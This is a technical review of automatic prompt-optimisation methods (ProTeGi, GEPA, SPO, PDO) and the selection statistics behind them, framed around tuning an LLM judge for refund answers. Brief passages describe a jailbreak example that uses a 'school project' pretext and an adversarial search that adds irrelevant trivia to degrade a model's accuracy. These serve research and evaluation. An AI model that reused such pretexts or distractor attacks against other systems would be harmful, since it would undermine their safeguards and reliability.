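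This is probably because the reviser seldom bases its changes on individual questions. It mostly adds general advice, such as to reason in steps or keep the answer within the length limit, which it can still do when the answers are wrong. On two of the three tasks, accuracy rose even when the reviser was told to improve the prompt without seeing any examples. Examples still helped, since rewriting from feedback beat rewriting without examples on the arithmetic and, in one of two comparisons, on the puzzles.

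Wrong labels are still a danger for a judge, because a reviewer who misunderstands the refund policy makes the same mistake every time. The wrong answers in these experiments were random or, on the science questions, the next option in the list, rather than the result of a misunderstanding. The shop's reviewers also largely decide what counts as a pass, whereas a science question has a right answer whatever its label.

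### Whether critiques find the real cause

In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 criticise and rewrite prompts for two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, on four reasoning and language tasks. To test whether GPT-4's criticism depended on real errors, they ran one experiment in which they flipped Llama 2's recorded answers to create false errors. The prompts GPT-4 wrote from false errors scored about as well as those from real errors on three tasks, and slightly lower on the fourth, counting objects.

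The critiques of real and false errors were similar too. On the counting task, GPT-4 often complained that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one. This complaint made up 20% of the critiques of Llama 2's real errors, 12% of those of its false errors and 22.7% of the critiques for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 sometimes made it about prompts that already addressed the issue. From the second round on, more than half of the critiques of a prompt repeated earlier ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 may have been guessing from its general knowledge of the task.

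A repeated critique may still be right, because the reviser may have found a real fault but worded the correction badly. Ma and colleagues took prompts from the first two rounds of rewriting and searched among paraphrases of them. The best paraphrase usually beat both the best prompt from the full critique method and the best paraphrase of the starting prompts. The critiques had therefore added something useful, but a single rewrite was often not worded in a way that suited the model.

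The model may also fail to follow a correct instruction. Ma and colleagues added simple requests to the prompts, such as including the word "Alright". In most rounds, Llama 2 followed them less than half the time and GPT-3.5 less than 30% of the time. In another experiment, the reviser wrote the task as explicit steps, added a worked example of following them and broke down whichever step had failed. Llama 2's accuracy at counting rose from 48.5% to 88.5% in two rounds, but without the worked example, the best prompt reached only 38.5%. If the shop's judge still passes late refunds after the prompt forbids them, a new diagnosis won't help, and the developer should try a worked example or a stronger judge.

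Pryzant and colleagues give examples of how a bad critique can lead to a bad rewrite of a judging prompt. In one, a user had asked for common child grooming techniques "for my school project", and the judge failed to flag this as a jailbreak. The model's critique was that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks. In the rewritten prompt, the judge had to decide whether a message was related to child grooming, which is a different task and an extreme form of patch. In the example on false statements, "Yes" meant a lie in the seed prompt and a true statement in the rewrite, so a judge that followed the rewrite would have reversed its verdicts. Scoring both rewrites on a selection set would quickly reveal these faults, so as long as selection works, a bad critique mainly wastes scoring runs.

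A false diagnosis that raises the score is harder to catch. The rule that effectively banned the answer "unknown" in the logic puzzles came from a critic model that couldn't see the correct answers. Its feedback stated that three characters in a puzzle all told the truth, although the puzzle left one of them undetermined. The reviser turned this into a claim that such puzzles always have definite answers. When the feedback included the correct answers, the reviser typically wrote milder and more accurate advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". That advice scored lower because the model still often answered "unknown" too early. A person who knows the policy should therefore read the new rules before the shop uses them.

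### Giving the reviser more evidence

True labels are the most basic help to give the model that criticises the prompt. *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (2024), a paper on grading students' short answers, cites evidence that models struggle to find errors but correct them reliably once they have the true labels. However, a label shows only that the verdict was wrong.

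GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025) gives the reviser more information about why a candidate scored as it did. It runs the candidate on a small batch of examples and records the execution trace, which is the text that each step of the system received and produced, including any reasoning. The scorer returns a score and written feedback, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the criteria that an answer failed. GEPA then selects one module, which is a model call with its own prompt, rotating through the modules in turn. The reviser receives that module's prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and rewrites only that prompt. GEPA runs the same batch again and discards the new version if the score hasn't improved. Versions that improve go on to a larger comparison, which has its own selection rule.

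In the shop's two-step judge, the trace would show that the list of promises contained "full refund approved" but no purchase date. The reviser could tell from the trace, but not from the label, that the second step couldn't apply the 30-day limit. Changing one prompt at a time also makes it easier to tell which edit caused a change in the score.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest using human graders' written explanations as feedback where available. For the kettle, a reviewer's note could be as short as "bought 41 days ago, limit is 30". In He and colleagues' tutoring project, accuracy improved only with the experts' explanations, which supports this idea. A reviewer who has already read the answer can add a sentence quickly, and the model then has much less to guess when it writes the critique.

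| Method | What the shop's reviser would receive |
|---|---|
| APE | Some answers with their pass or fail labels, and no prompt |
| OPRO | Earlier prompts in order of score, and a few labelled answers |
| ProTeGi | The current prompt and four misjudged answers |
| TextGrad | The current prompt, the verdicts it led to and a criticism of them |
| GEPA | One module's prompt, the full traces, the scores and any written reasons |

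One prompt that GEPA rewrote using this kind of evidence belongs to a question-answering system that searches for documents twice. The seed prompt for the second search was a one-line request for a query. The optimised version has lengthy instructions to look for what the first search missed and not to rephrase the original question. It also includes an example in which the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, and it recommends the query "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". This example seems to come from a single training question. It is probably harmless as an illustration of the general rule, but without the rule it would be a patch for that question.

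Other methods change what the reviser receives. *StraGo* (2024) gives it successes as well as failures, to prevent "prompt drift", in which a new prompt fixes some failures but breaks cases that were right before. If most of the shop's 12 errors are bad answers that the judge passed, a reviser that receives only those will tend to make the prompt stricter, and the judge may start to fail good answers. Including some of the 38 correct verdicts would show the reviser what it has to preserve. In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026), a diagnostic function criticises each wrong response and groups the critiques into recurring patterns before the reviser edits the prompt. This should discourage patches, since a rule for a pattern has to cover several cases.

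There is clearer evidence that newer models have changed how prompts are rewritten than that they have changed how errors are diagnosed. Yang and colleagues found that OPRO's prompts kept improving over many steps, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a fairly complex prompt in the first step and then gained little on the training questions. Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's success partly to models' improved ability to follow instructions and reflect on errors. Earlier research often found that choosing good examples for a prompt helped more than rewriting its instructions. The wrong-answer experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the closest thing to a repeat of the false-error test on a newer model, and they gave a similar result. The strongest models of late 2026 may diagnose errors better, but neither study included them.

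A small model that revises its own prompt may gain nothing. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o-mini both to do the tasks and to rewrite the prompts based on its errors, over three rounds with 100 to 300 labelled examples. Average accuracy over six tasks was between 74.0% and 74.3%, compared with 74.5% for the original prompts. On the two tasks closest to judging, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3 points for recognising logical fallacies and changed by −1 to +1 points for checking facts. GEPA, however, raised Qwen3 8B's average score by almost 10 points when Qwen3 8B also revised the prompts. The tasks differed, but GEPA's use of traces and written feedback may well explain part of the contrast.

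### Which edits go with better or worse scores

If revisers tend to add the same kinds of advice, it is useful to know which kinds help. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied 19,803 pairs of consecutive prompts from optimisation runs, with the change in accuracy on a fixed set of questions after each edit. The main analysis uses 2,095 pairs from DSPy, a toolkit that tunes both instructions and examples. The other 17,708, from TextGrad and GEPA, serve as a partial check. The runs involved five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, and 11 datasets in five groups: commonsense, maths, logic, sequential tasks and multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. None of the datasets involves grading another model's answers.

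Gong and Wen classified the edits in three ways. They had GPT-4o rate every prompt from 1 to 10 on 12 features, such as clarity, irrelevant material and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning, and counted a rise in a rating as an edit of that kind. They used a program to measure properties of the text, including its length, the number of examples and the frequency of words like "first" and "then". They also used a pattern search to sort newly inserted passages into four families: general calls for reasoning, numbered steps, meta-instructions ("make sure to", "do not") and demands for brevity or simplicity ("concisely", "avoid"). GPT-4o's ratings are rough, because only 7 of the 19 correlations Gong and Wen expected appeared between the ratings and the text measures.

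A plain comparison of average gains would mislead, because optimisers don't choose their edits at random. They might, for example, add "make sure to" mainly to long prompts. Gong and Wen therefore estimated the probability e(X) that a prompt would receive a given edit, based on its state beforehand: its length, its number of examples, its room for improvement, the model, the dataset, the optimiser and the round. They then gave each pair a weight,

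w = P / e(X) if the prompt received the edit

w = (1 − P) / (1 − e(X)) if it did not

where P is the overall share of pairs with that edit. The estimate is the weighted average gain with the edit minus the weighted average gain without it. Unlikely edits count for more, which makes the two groups resemble each other in everything that X includes.

Eleven of the 60 tests of GPT-4o's ratings looked significant, compared with about three expected by chance. After a correction for the number of tests, two of the eleven remained significant, as did two of the 15 tests on inserted phrases.

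| Edit | Group of tasks | Difference in accuracy gain (points) | Where the effect comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant or redundant material | Sequential | −6.0 | One dataset |
| More encouragement to monitor reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 | The same dataset |
| Meta-instructions | Maths | −10.3 | Mostly one of two datasets |
| Demands for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 | Both datasets |

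The result for logic is the best supported, since accuracy fell on both datasets. In maths, the unweighted loss was 27.7 points on one dataset and 1.9 on the other, where only 14 edits were of this kind. Accuracy on the maths tasks also started at 97% on average, so it had little room to rise. Both sequential results come from a single puzzle about the last letters of words, although the paper's conclusion states that every finding is based on at least two datasets. The result for irrelevant material also conflicts with the result for word count, the text measure that Gong and Wen pair with it. On the same puzzle, longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points.

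The published counts also appear inconsistent. In one table, three of the 11 datasets account for 2,088 of the 2,095 pairs, but another table lists more than 1,200 edits from other datasets. Either some counts are wrong or the tables use different data.

Weaker patterns, which were not statistically significant after the correction, suggest that the same edit can help on one task and not another. Words about steps and reasoning were associated with gains in logic and on the sequential puzzle but with losses in maths, and longer prompts were associated with losses on multi-hop questions. The TextGrad and GEPA records showed associations in the same direction for prompt length and, on sequential tasks, for reasoning words, but the differences were only about 1 to 4 points and this check didn't repeat the full weighting.

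Gong and Wen stress that all these estimates are associations. The weights correct only for what the researchers measured. An optimiser may add "make sure to" because the previous prompts kept failing, in which case the phrase didn't cause the loss. Edits also often occur together, and 24% of the pairs contained both a call for reasoning and a meta-instruction. In the records, inserting calls for reasoning into maths prompts was associated with a loss of 4.8 points. But when Gong and Wen added a structured request for step-by-step reasoning in a small experiment, a small Qwen model's accuracy on 25 maths questions rose from 28% to 60%. They also combined their estimates into a score for predicting which types of task benefit from optimisation, but it did worse than chance on types it hadn't been fitted to.

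Controlled tests are more informative. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it search for additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. A prompt with trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the placeholder from the format instructions instead of its answer. The search was designed to find a worst case, but the result shows that irrelevant text can greatly reduce accuracy. The shop's developer can run a milder version of the test. If the reviser adds "be concise" to the judge prompt, the developer can have the judge grade the same answers with and without the phrase and count the verdicts that change.

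## Choosing which prompts survive each round

The shop's 12 errors led to 36 candidates, and the developer must decide which go on to another round. Most will probably be no better than the prompt they came from. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank queries and solving maths problems. They checked every candidate on 600 extra examples. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task.

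A selection rule therefore has to reject most of the reviser's prompts using few judge runs. Grading the 50 selection answers with all 36 candidates would take 1,800 runs in the first round alone.

### Keeping one prompt or several

Greedy selection keeps the highest-scoring candidate and rewrites only that one in the next round. Scoring eight candidates on all 50 answers takes 400 runs per round. Because greedy selection keeps only one candidate, it can discard useful changes. Suppose one candidate adds the refund rule and judges 40 answers correctly, while another defines more carefully what counts as a solved problem and judges 39 correctly. Greedy selection drops the second candidate, even though it may correct different errors and the one-answer difference could easily be luck.

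Beam search keeps the top K candidates and rewrites all of them. ProTeGi keeps four and runs for six rounds. With eight candidates from each of four parents, the shop would need 1,600 runs per round. Pryzant and colleagues compared beam search with greedy selection and with a single round of candidates, using the same number of model calls for each. On jailbreaks, beam search had an F1 of 0.85, greedy selection 0.82 and the single round 0.80. In the same order, the scores were 0.67, 0.63 and 0.63 on false statements, and 0.88, 0.85 and 0.87 on sarcasm. They report the best test score among the prompts in the final beam, which probably favours a search that ends with four prompts over one that ends with one.

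A beam doesn't guarantee variety, since its four prompts may be paraphrases of the same rewrite. It can also favour prompts that suit only the examples used for scoring. *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) found that even a small beam, two prompts wide and two rounds deep, consistently reached the best scores on those examples, but some of the improvements were specific to them. Another option is Monte Carlo tree search, which can return to an earlier prompt when a line of rewrites stops improving. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) describes this as the search's main advantage over methods that only move forward.

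Neither greedy selection nor beam search protects against a bad round unless the current prompt also competes. In ProTeGi's published algorithm, only the new versions can enter the next beam, so a good parent drops out even if all its rewrites are worse. A rollback rule prevents this by going back to the current prompt p(t) whenever the candidate scores lower:

p(t+1) = whichever of p(t) and the candidate scores higher on the selection set

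*No Loss, No Gain* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in a method called GRACE. It writes one candidate at a time and rejects any that doesn't raise the selection score. After five rejections in a row, the reviser shortens the prompt and replaces instructions about particular cases with more general ones. The search then continues from the shortened version, even if it doesn't score higher. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, GRACE reached 94.2% accuracy with at most 80 candidates, while ProTeGi reached 90.6% with about 300. When Shi and colleagues accepted every candidate instead, the search on TREC kept getting stuck at lower scores.

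The decisions in such a search can depend on one or two examples. In one published GRACE run on deciding whether one text follows from another, three accepted rewrites raised the selection score from 89.3% to 91.1%, then 92.9%, then 94.6%. GRACE rejected the next two rewrites, which scored 92.9% and 91.1%. These figures fit a selection set of 56 examples, which would mean each accepted rewrite gained one correct answer and the rejected ones lost one or two. Rejecting lower-scoring rewrites can prevent obvious damage, but it can't distinguish a small improvement from chance.

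Hu and Tang found that demanding stronger evidence before accepting a candidate didn't reliably beat the plain keep-if-better rule over complete searches. They tested three stricter rules: one required a statistically significant improvement, one chose a candidate on half of the selection set and confirmed it on the other half, and one set a threshold based on a pilot run. On TREC, the two models scored 7.4 and 12.3 points lower with the significance test because it rejected too many real improvements. A strict test is probably more useful at the end, when the developer decides whether to replace the seed prompt.

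### Spending judge runs on promising candidates

Giving every candidate prompt the same number of judge runs wastes many runs on clearly bad prompts. Dividing a limited number of trials among options of uncertain quality is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines. Each candidate prompt corresponds to a machine, and using it to grade one random answer corresponds to a pull.

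ProTeGi's default rule is called UCB, for upper confidence bound. At step t it picks the prompt p with the highest value of

Q(p) + c · sqrt( log t / N(p) )

where Q(p) is the prompt's average score so far, N(p) is the number of answers it has graded and c sets how much the rule favours uncertain prompts. A prompt gets more runs if it has done well or if it has had few runs. With a budget of 25 runs per prompt, UCB led to an F1 of 0.83 on jailbreaks and 0.66 on false statements, compared with 0.77 and 0.59 when Pryzant and colleagues divided the runs equally. Equal division still reached only 0.77 and 0.61 with 50 runs per prompt, so UCB did better with half the budget.

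Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, argue that UCB has the wrong aim because it was designed to maximise the total reward collected during testing, as when a website earns money while it tests adverts. In a prompt search only the final prompt matters, so every run should go towards finding the best one. One method designed for this is sequential halving, which divides the runs equally between phases and drops the worse half of the candidates after each phase.

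With eight candidate prompts and 120 judge runs, the shop would have three phases of 40 runs. The judge grades five answers with each of the eight prompts, ten more with each of the best four, and another 20 with each of the best two. The last two prompts are then tested on 35 answers each, compared with 15 if the runs were divided equally among all eight. Shi and colleagues (2024) report that sequential halving and a similar method improved results by 3% to 16% on average over earlier selection methods, with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as the task models. But UCB did slightly better than sequential halving in the earlier tests by Pryzant and colleagues, so the theoretical argument isn't enough to choose between them.

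The saving is worthwhile when there are many candidates. In a comparison on TREC by Shi and colleagues (2025), running the task model cost $2.00 for ProTeGi, which uses a bandit rule, and $6.50 to $7.30 for each of three methods without one. All four methods evaluated about the same number of candidates.

Early elimination is risky for a judge, however. A candidate prompt that judges 80% of answers correctly has about a one in four chance of getting at most three of its first five right. The reviewers fail only one answer in five, so about a third of random groups of five contain no failed answers, and the developer can't tell from those groups whether a prompt catches bad answers. The developer can reduce this risk by including several failed answers in the first phase.

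A bandit rule can also look for the prompt that scores best on one measure among those that meet a minimum on another. The shop, for example, may want the prompt that catches the most bad answers while still passing at least 90% of the good ones. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) develops methods for this kind of choice.

### How GEPA uses a Pareto set

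All the rules so far rank candidates by an average, which hides the examples that each one gets right. GEPA, whose rewriting step reads full traces and written feedback, keeps a separate score for every example in the selection set. Agrawal and colleagues give the algorithm as follows:

1. Score the seed prompt on every selection example and put it in the pool.
2. Choose a parent from the pool, using the scores on individual examples.
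3. Run the parent on a small batch from the feedback set, three examples in the published experiments, and have the reviser rewrite it.
4. Run the new version on the same batch. Discard it unless its average score is higher than the parent's.
5. Score a version that passes on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the rollout budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

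The small batch saves a lot of computation. For HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents, the selection set had 300 examples. Rejecting a bad rewrite after the batch check takes six rollouts, three for the parent and three for the rewrite, and avoids running the rewrite on all 300. Even so, GEPA spends most of its rollouts on the selection set.

The check suits a pass/fail judge less well. The shop's seed prompt judges 38 of the 50 feedback answers correctly, so about 43% of random batches of three contain no error. No rewrite can score higher on such a batch, so the round is wasted. A larger batch, or one that always includes an error, would avoid this. A patch can also pass easily because the reviser has just read the three examples. Only step 5 tests whether a new rule works on other answers.

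In step 2, GEPA finds the highest score that any candidate has reached on each example. It then removes every dominated candidate, meaning one that another candidate matches or beats on every example and beats on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto set. GEPA counts the examples f(p) on which candidate p has the highest score, including ties, and chooses a parent at random with

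P(choose p) = f(p) / (sum of f over the Pareto set)

Suppose there are three candidates and three selection examples, with 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average | Examples led | Chance of being the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | removed | 0 |

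C ties with A on the first and third examples but loses on the second, so A dominates it. B has the same average as C, but it stays because it is the only candidate that gets the third example right. If that example is the late refund, B may contain the rule that A lacks. Greedy selection would rewrite only A, and a beam of two would keep A and either B or C, chosen at random.

Removing C affects only the choice of parent. *AdaGEPA* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that such candidates stay in the pool. C will still never be chosen as a parent, because A also stays there and will always dominate it. *optimize_anything* (2026), a more general tool that uses GEPA for its searches, still chooses parents by how often they appear in the Pareto set, on the grounds that a single average discards useful information.

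With pass/fail verdicts, the rule gives little preference to better prompts. Suppose the Pareto set contains two prompts, the first right on 42 of the 50 answers and the second on 38, and no candidate is right on the four hardest answers. Both prompts tie for the top score of 0 on those four, so f is 46 for the first and 42 for the second. GEPA would choose them with probabilities of 52% and 48%. A weak prompt can also stay in the set by matching one wrong label that all the better prompts contradict. Scores on a longer scale, or separate scores for each criterion, would produce fewer ties.

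### GEPA's results and the effect of its selection rule

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks: HotpotQA, finding documents to check a claim (HoVer), following precise output constraints (IFBench), removing private details from requests (PUPA) and two sets of maths problems (AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math). GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose from 53.0 with the seed prompts to 65.2 with GEPA's. It reached 59.1 with TextGrad and 58.7 with MIPROv2, which searches for a combination of instructions and worked examples.

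GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average from 45.2 to 54.9 with about 3,900 rollouts per task. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, reached 48.9 with 24,000 rollouts. GRPO did better on AIME-2025, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%. An optional step that merges the prompts of two successful candidates raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by another point but lowered Qwen3 8B's by more than two points.

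Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule by changing only how GEPA chose which prompt to rewrite. On four of the tasks with Qwen3 8B, the seed prompts averaged 48.8. The average rose to 54.9 when GEPA always rewrote the best candidate, to 54.0 with a beam of four, and to 61.3 with the Pareto rule, which did best on all four tasks. On IFBench, always rewriting the best candidate lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4. The published search tree for that rule shows one early improvement, followed by repeated failed attempts to refine the same prompt until the budget ran out.

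A lead of more than six points is too large to come only from the choice of test examples, since each test set had 221 to 300 of them. But the comparison gives one score per task and rule, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated searches.

A more basic objection is that much of GEPA's gain might come simply from trying many prompts and keeping the best. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested this with a method that has no reflection and no evolution. In each round, a model sees a few randomly chosen training examples and writes a new prompt from scratch. The method scores the prompt on a fixed set of 15 to 50 selection examples and keeps it if it beats the best so far. This is close to the original APE, used here as a control. The table gives Chen's results for GPT-4.1-mini, including a new run of GEPA:

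| Task | Seed prompt | GEPA | Propose and select | GEPA rollouts | Propose-and-select rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 1,839 | 620 |
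| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The simple method matched GEPA's average with fewer than half the rollouts and cost about a third less. GEPA still led by 6 points on HotpotQA and nearly 5 on LiveBench-Math. Both tasks require several steps of reasoning, and traces may help the reviser find the step that failed, but the audit didn't test this separately. With Qwen3 8B the averages were also close, at 62.5 for GEPA and 62.1 for the simple method.

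The tie depends partly on the budgets. Chen first gave the simple method 620 rollouts on HoVer, and it scored only 45.7. The score in the table comes from a second run with as many rollouts as GEPA. With the first run's score, the simple method's average would have been 59.6. A longer search also helped on HotpotQA, where 6,120 rollouts raised the score to 63.7 and reduced GEPA's lead to 1.3 points.

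The audit has other limitations. Each model wrote its own prompts, so the results don't show whether criticism helps more when it comes from a stronger model. The comparison used a single random seed, and a repeat could favour either method by a few points. None of the six tasks was a judging benchmark.

The closest evidence to judging comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, based on StablePrompt, an earlier method that uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Chen removed the training but still proposed and selected prompts. On six standard sets of language classification tasks, the simpler version averaged 77.1% and the full method 76.7%, over three seeds with a small Gemma model. This agrees with the tests of ProTeGi, in which paraphrasing without critique gave most of the gain on yes/no tasks.

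Greedy selection, which keeps only the best prompt, worked in Chen's simple method but performed poorly in GEPA's own tests, probably because the two methods write candidates differently. GEPA rewrites an existing prompt, so under greedy selection every later candidate descends from the one that was kept. Chen's method starts afresh in each round, so keeping only the best doesn't narrow what it tries next. A Pareto set is therefore most useful when new prompts build on old ones. For a short judge prompt, proposing and selecting is a sensible first attempt, and the developer can add criticism if too many errors remain.

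### Why the winner's score is too high

Whichever rule the developer uses, the winning prompt's selection score tends to overstate its accuracy. Suppose the reviser writes 20 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer tests each on its own random sample of 50 answers. The standard error of each score is 5.7 points, so some will score in the 70s and others near 90%. The developer picks the candidate with the highest score, which is about 90.6% on average, even though its true accuracy is 80%.

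The calculation uses the average of the largest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, written κ(K) here:

expected best score ≈ p + κ(K) · sqrt( p(1 − p) / n )

For 20 candidates, κ is 1.87, so the expected best score is 80 + 1.87 × 5.66 = 90.6%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a slightly lower 89.9%, because scores this close to 100% don't quite follow the normal curve. The table shows the formula's expected best score for different numbers of candidates and answers, with true accuracy fixed at 80%.

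| Answers per candidate | 5 candidates | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 86.6% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| 100 | 84.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| 400 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.0% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains, for randomised experiments, that it arises because the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest of the average scores. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that researchers can introduce the same bias without an automatic search, by comparing a few prompts on one labelled dataset and reporting the best score.

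In practice, all the candidates grade the same 50 answers, and this reduces the inflation. The luck of an easy or hard sample affects them all alike and averages out over many samples, so only the luck that differs between candidates can push a winner ahead. Hu and Tang model each measured gain as the sum of three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + the candidate's own error

For equally good candidates, the inflation is κ(K) times the standard error of the last part. That standard error is sqrt( d / 2n ), where d is the share of answers on which two candidates give different verdicts. Prompts with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors would differ on 32% of answers, which gives the 90.6% above. Rewrites of the same prompt usually agree more often than that. If two candidates differ on 10% of answers, the standard error is 3.2 points and the expected best of 20 falls to 85.9%.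 Hu and Tang's measurements suggest that their candidates typically differed on a few percent to about a fifth of the examples.

Shared examples don't make the winner's score accurate, however. If the 50 answers in the shop's only selection set are easier than usual, the winner's score will be too high for that reason too.

When the candidates really do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If s is the standard deviation of their true accuracies and e is the standard error of a candidate's own luck, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

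s² / (s² + e²)

With s at 3 points and e at 3.2, this is a little under half. The best of 20 candidates would score about 8 points above their average but really be about 4 points better. Choosing it is still right if all the candidates have graded the same answers, because it is then the best guess available. Adding more candidates still helps, but slowly. Going from 20 to 100 takes five times as many judge runs and raises κ from 1.87 to 2.51, which increases both the winner's real lead and the amount by which its score overstates that lead by about a third.

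A developer can check whether a gain is larger than luck would produce. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the winner's and the seed's scores on each selection example, shifted these differences to average zero, and flipped their signs at random. They repeated this for as many simulated candidates as the search had tried and recorded the largest gain. For GEPA on HotpotQA, with DeepSeek V4 Flash and nine candidates, the typical gain from luck alone was 2.6 points on 100 examples. The actual winner had gained only 1.3 points, and it did no better than the seed on the test set. On a maths benchmark, the winner of three candidates had gained 6.0 points, more than 95% of the simulated gains, and the improvement also appeared on the test set.

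Their shortcut formula replaces κ(K) with sqrt(2 ln K), which is too large for a short search. For four candidates it gives 1.67, but Hu and Tang put the correct value at 1.03. The simulation is the better check, although it treats the candidates as unrelated and they are often rewrites of one another.

These calculations describe a single choice on fresh examples, but most searches reuse the same selection set in every round. By the second round, the current prompt has won partly by luck on those 50 answers. A better candidate without that luck may score lower, and a keep-if-better rule would then reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It may block some bad rewrites as well as good ones, and their experiments don't show which effect is larger.

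## Scoring prompts without human labels

Every selection rule so far depends on human labels. Without labels, a model could choose between the candidate prompts instead. We call this model the evaluator, to distinguish it from the judge, whose prompt the reviser rewrites. The evaluator compares two prompts' outputs and picks the better ones, and the prompt that wins more often is kept. Researchers have mostly used this method on prompts for answering questions. It is riskier for judge prompts, because their outputs are verdicts, and picking the better verdict requires the evaluator to do the same task as the judge.

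### Comparing outputs in pairs

In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called SPO that needs only three unlabelled questions:

1. Run the starting prompt on the three questions and keep the outputs.
2. Show the reviser the best prompt so far and its outputs, and ask for an improved version.
3. Run the new prompt on the same questions.
4. Have the evaluator compare the two sets of outputs four times, in random order.
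5. Keep the new prompt if its outputs win, and otherwise keep the old one.
6. Repeat from step 2, ten times in the published experiments.

Each round of SPO takes eight model calls: one to rewrite the prompt, three to run it and four to compare outputs. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini answered the questions and compared the outputs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the prompts. SPO averaged 66.9 over five benchmarks, compared with 63.8 for a standard step-by-step prompt and 66.6 for OPRO, which used labels. SPO cost $0.15 per dataset, while five methods that used labels cost between $2.71 and $13.14.

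In LIAR, one of the benchmarks, the model judges whether political statements are true or false. SPO, which searches without labels, had an F1 of 67.1, compared with 67.6 for OPRO, which uses labels, and 65.4 for the step-by-step prompt. The two searches therefore did about equally well, but neither improved much on the step-by-step prompt. If a fifth of the verdicts changed, confirming SPO's gain of 1.7 points would take more than 2,000 test examples.

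### Choosing which prompts to compare

SPO drops the loser of each comparison for good, so one mistake by the evaluator can eliminate the better prompt. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts and compares them repeatedly. A pool of 50 has 1,225 possible pairs, too many to test each one thoroughly. The paper's method, PDO, treats the choice of pairs as a dueling bandit, a bandit problem in which each trial shows only which of two options won.

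Let μ(i, j) be the probability that the evaluator prefers prompt i's output to prompt j's on a random input. Ideally one prompt would beat every other more than half the time, but preferences can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. PDO therefore looks for the prompt with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of rivals it beats:

C(i) = number of prompts j with μ(i, j) > 1/2

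Nobody knows μ, so PDO estimates it from W(i, j), the number of times i has beaten j so far. Each round has these steps:

1. Shortlist the prompts that could still have the highest Copeland score, giving each the benefit of the doubt where it has had few comparisons.
2. For each pairing of a shortlisted prompt, draw a plausible win rate at random from the distribution Beta( W(i, j) + 1, W(j, i) + 1 ). The prompt that wins the most pairings in this draw is the first contestant.
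3. Among the rivals that the first contestant hasn't clearly beaten, draw again and choose the one with the highest win rate against it.
4. Run both prompts on a batch of inputs, let the evaluator pick a winner for each, and update the counts.

The random draws, known as Thompson sampling, keep PDO comparing prompts whose quality is still uncertain. If a prompt has won six of ten comparisons with a rival, a draw still ranks the rival higher 27% of the time. After rounds 10 and 20, PDO replaces the ten weakest prompts with ten new ones. The reviser writes these by changing the tone or wording of the top three prompts or by adding invented examples to them. After round 30, PDO selects the prompt with the highest Copeland score.

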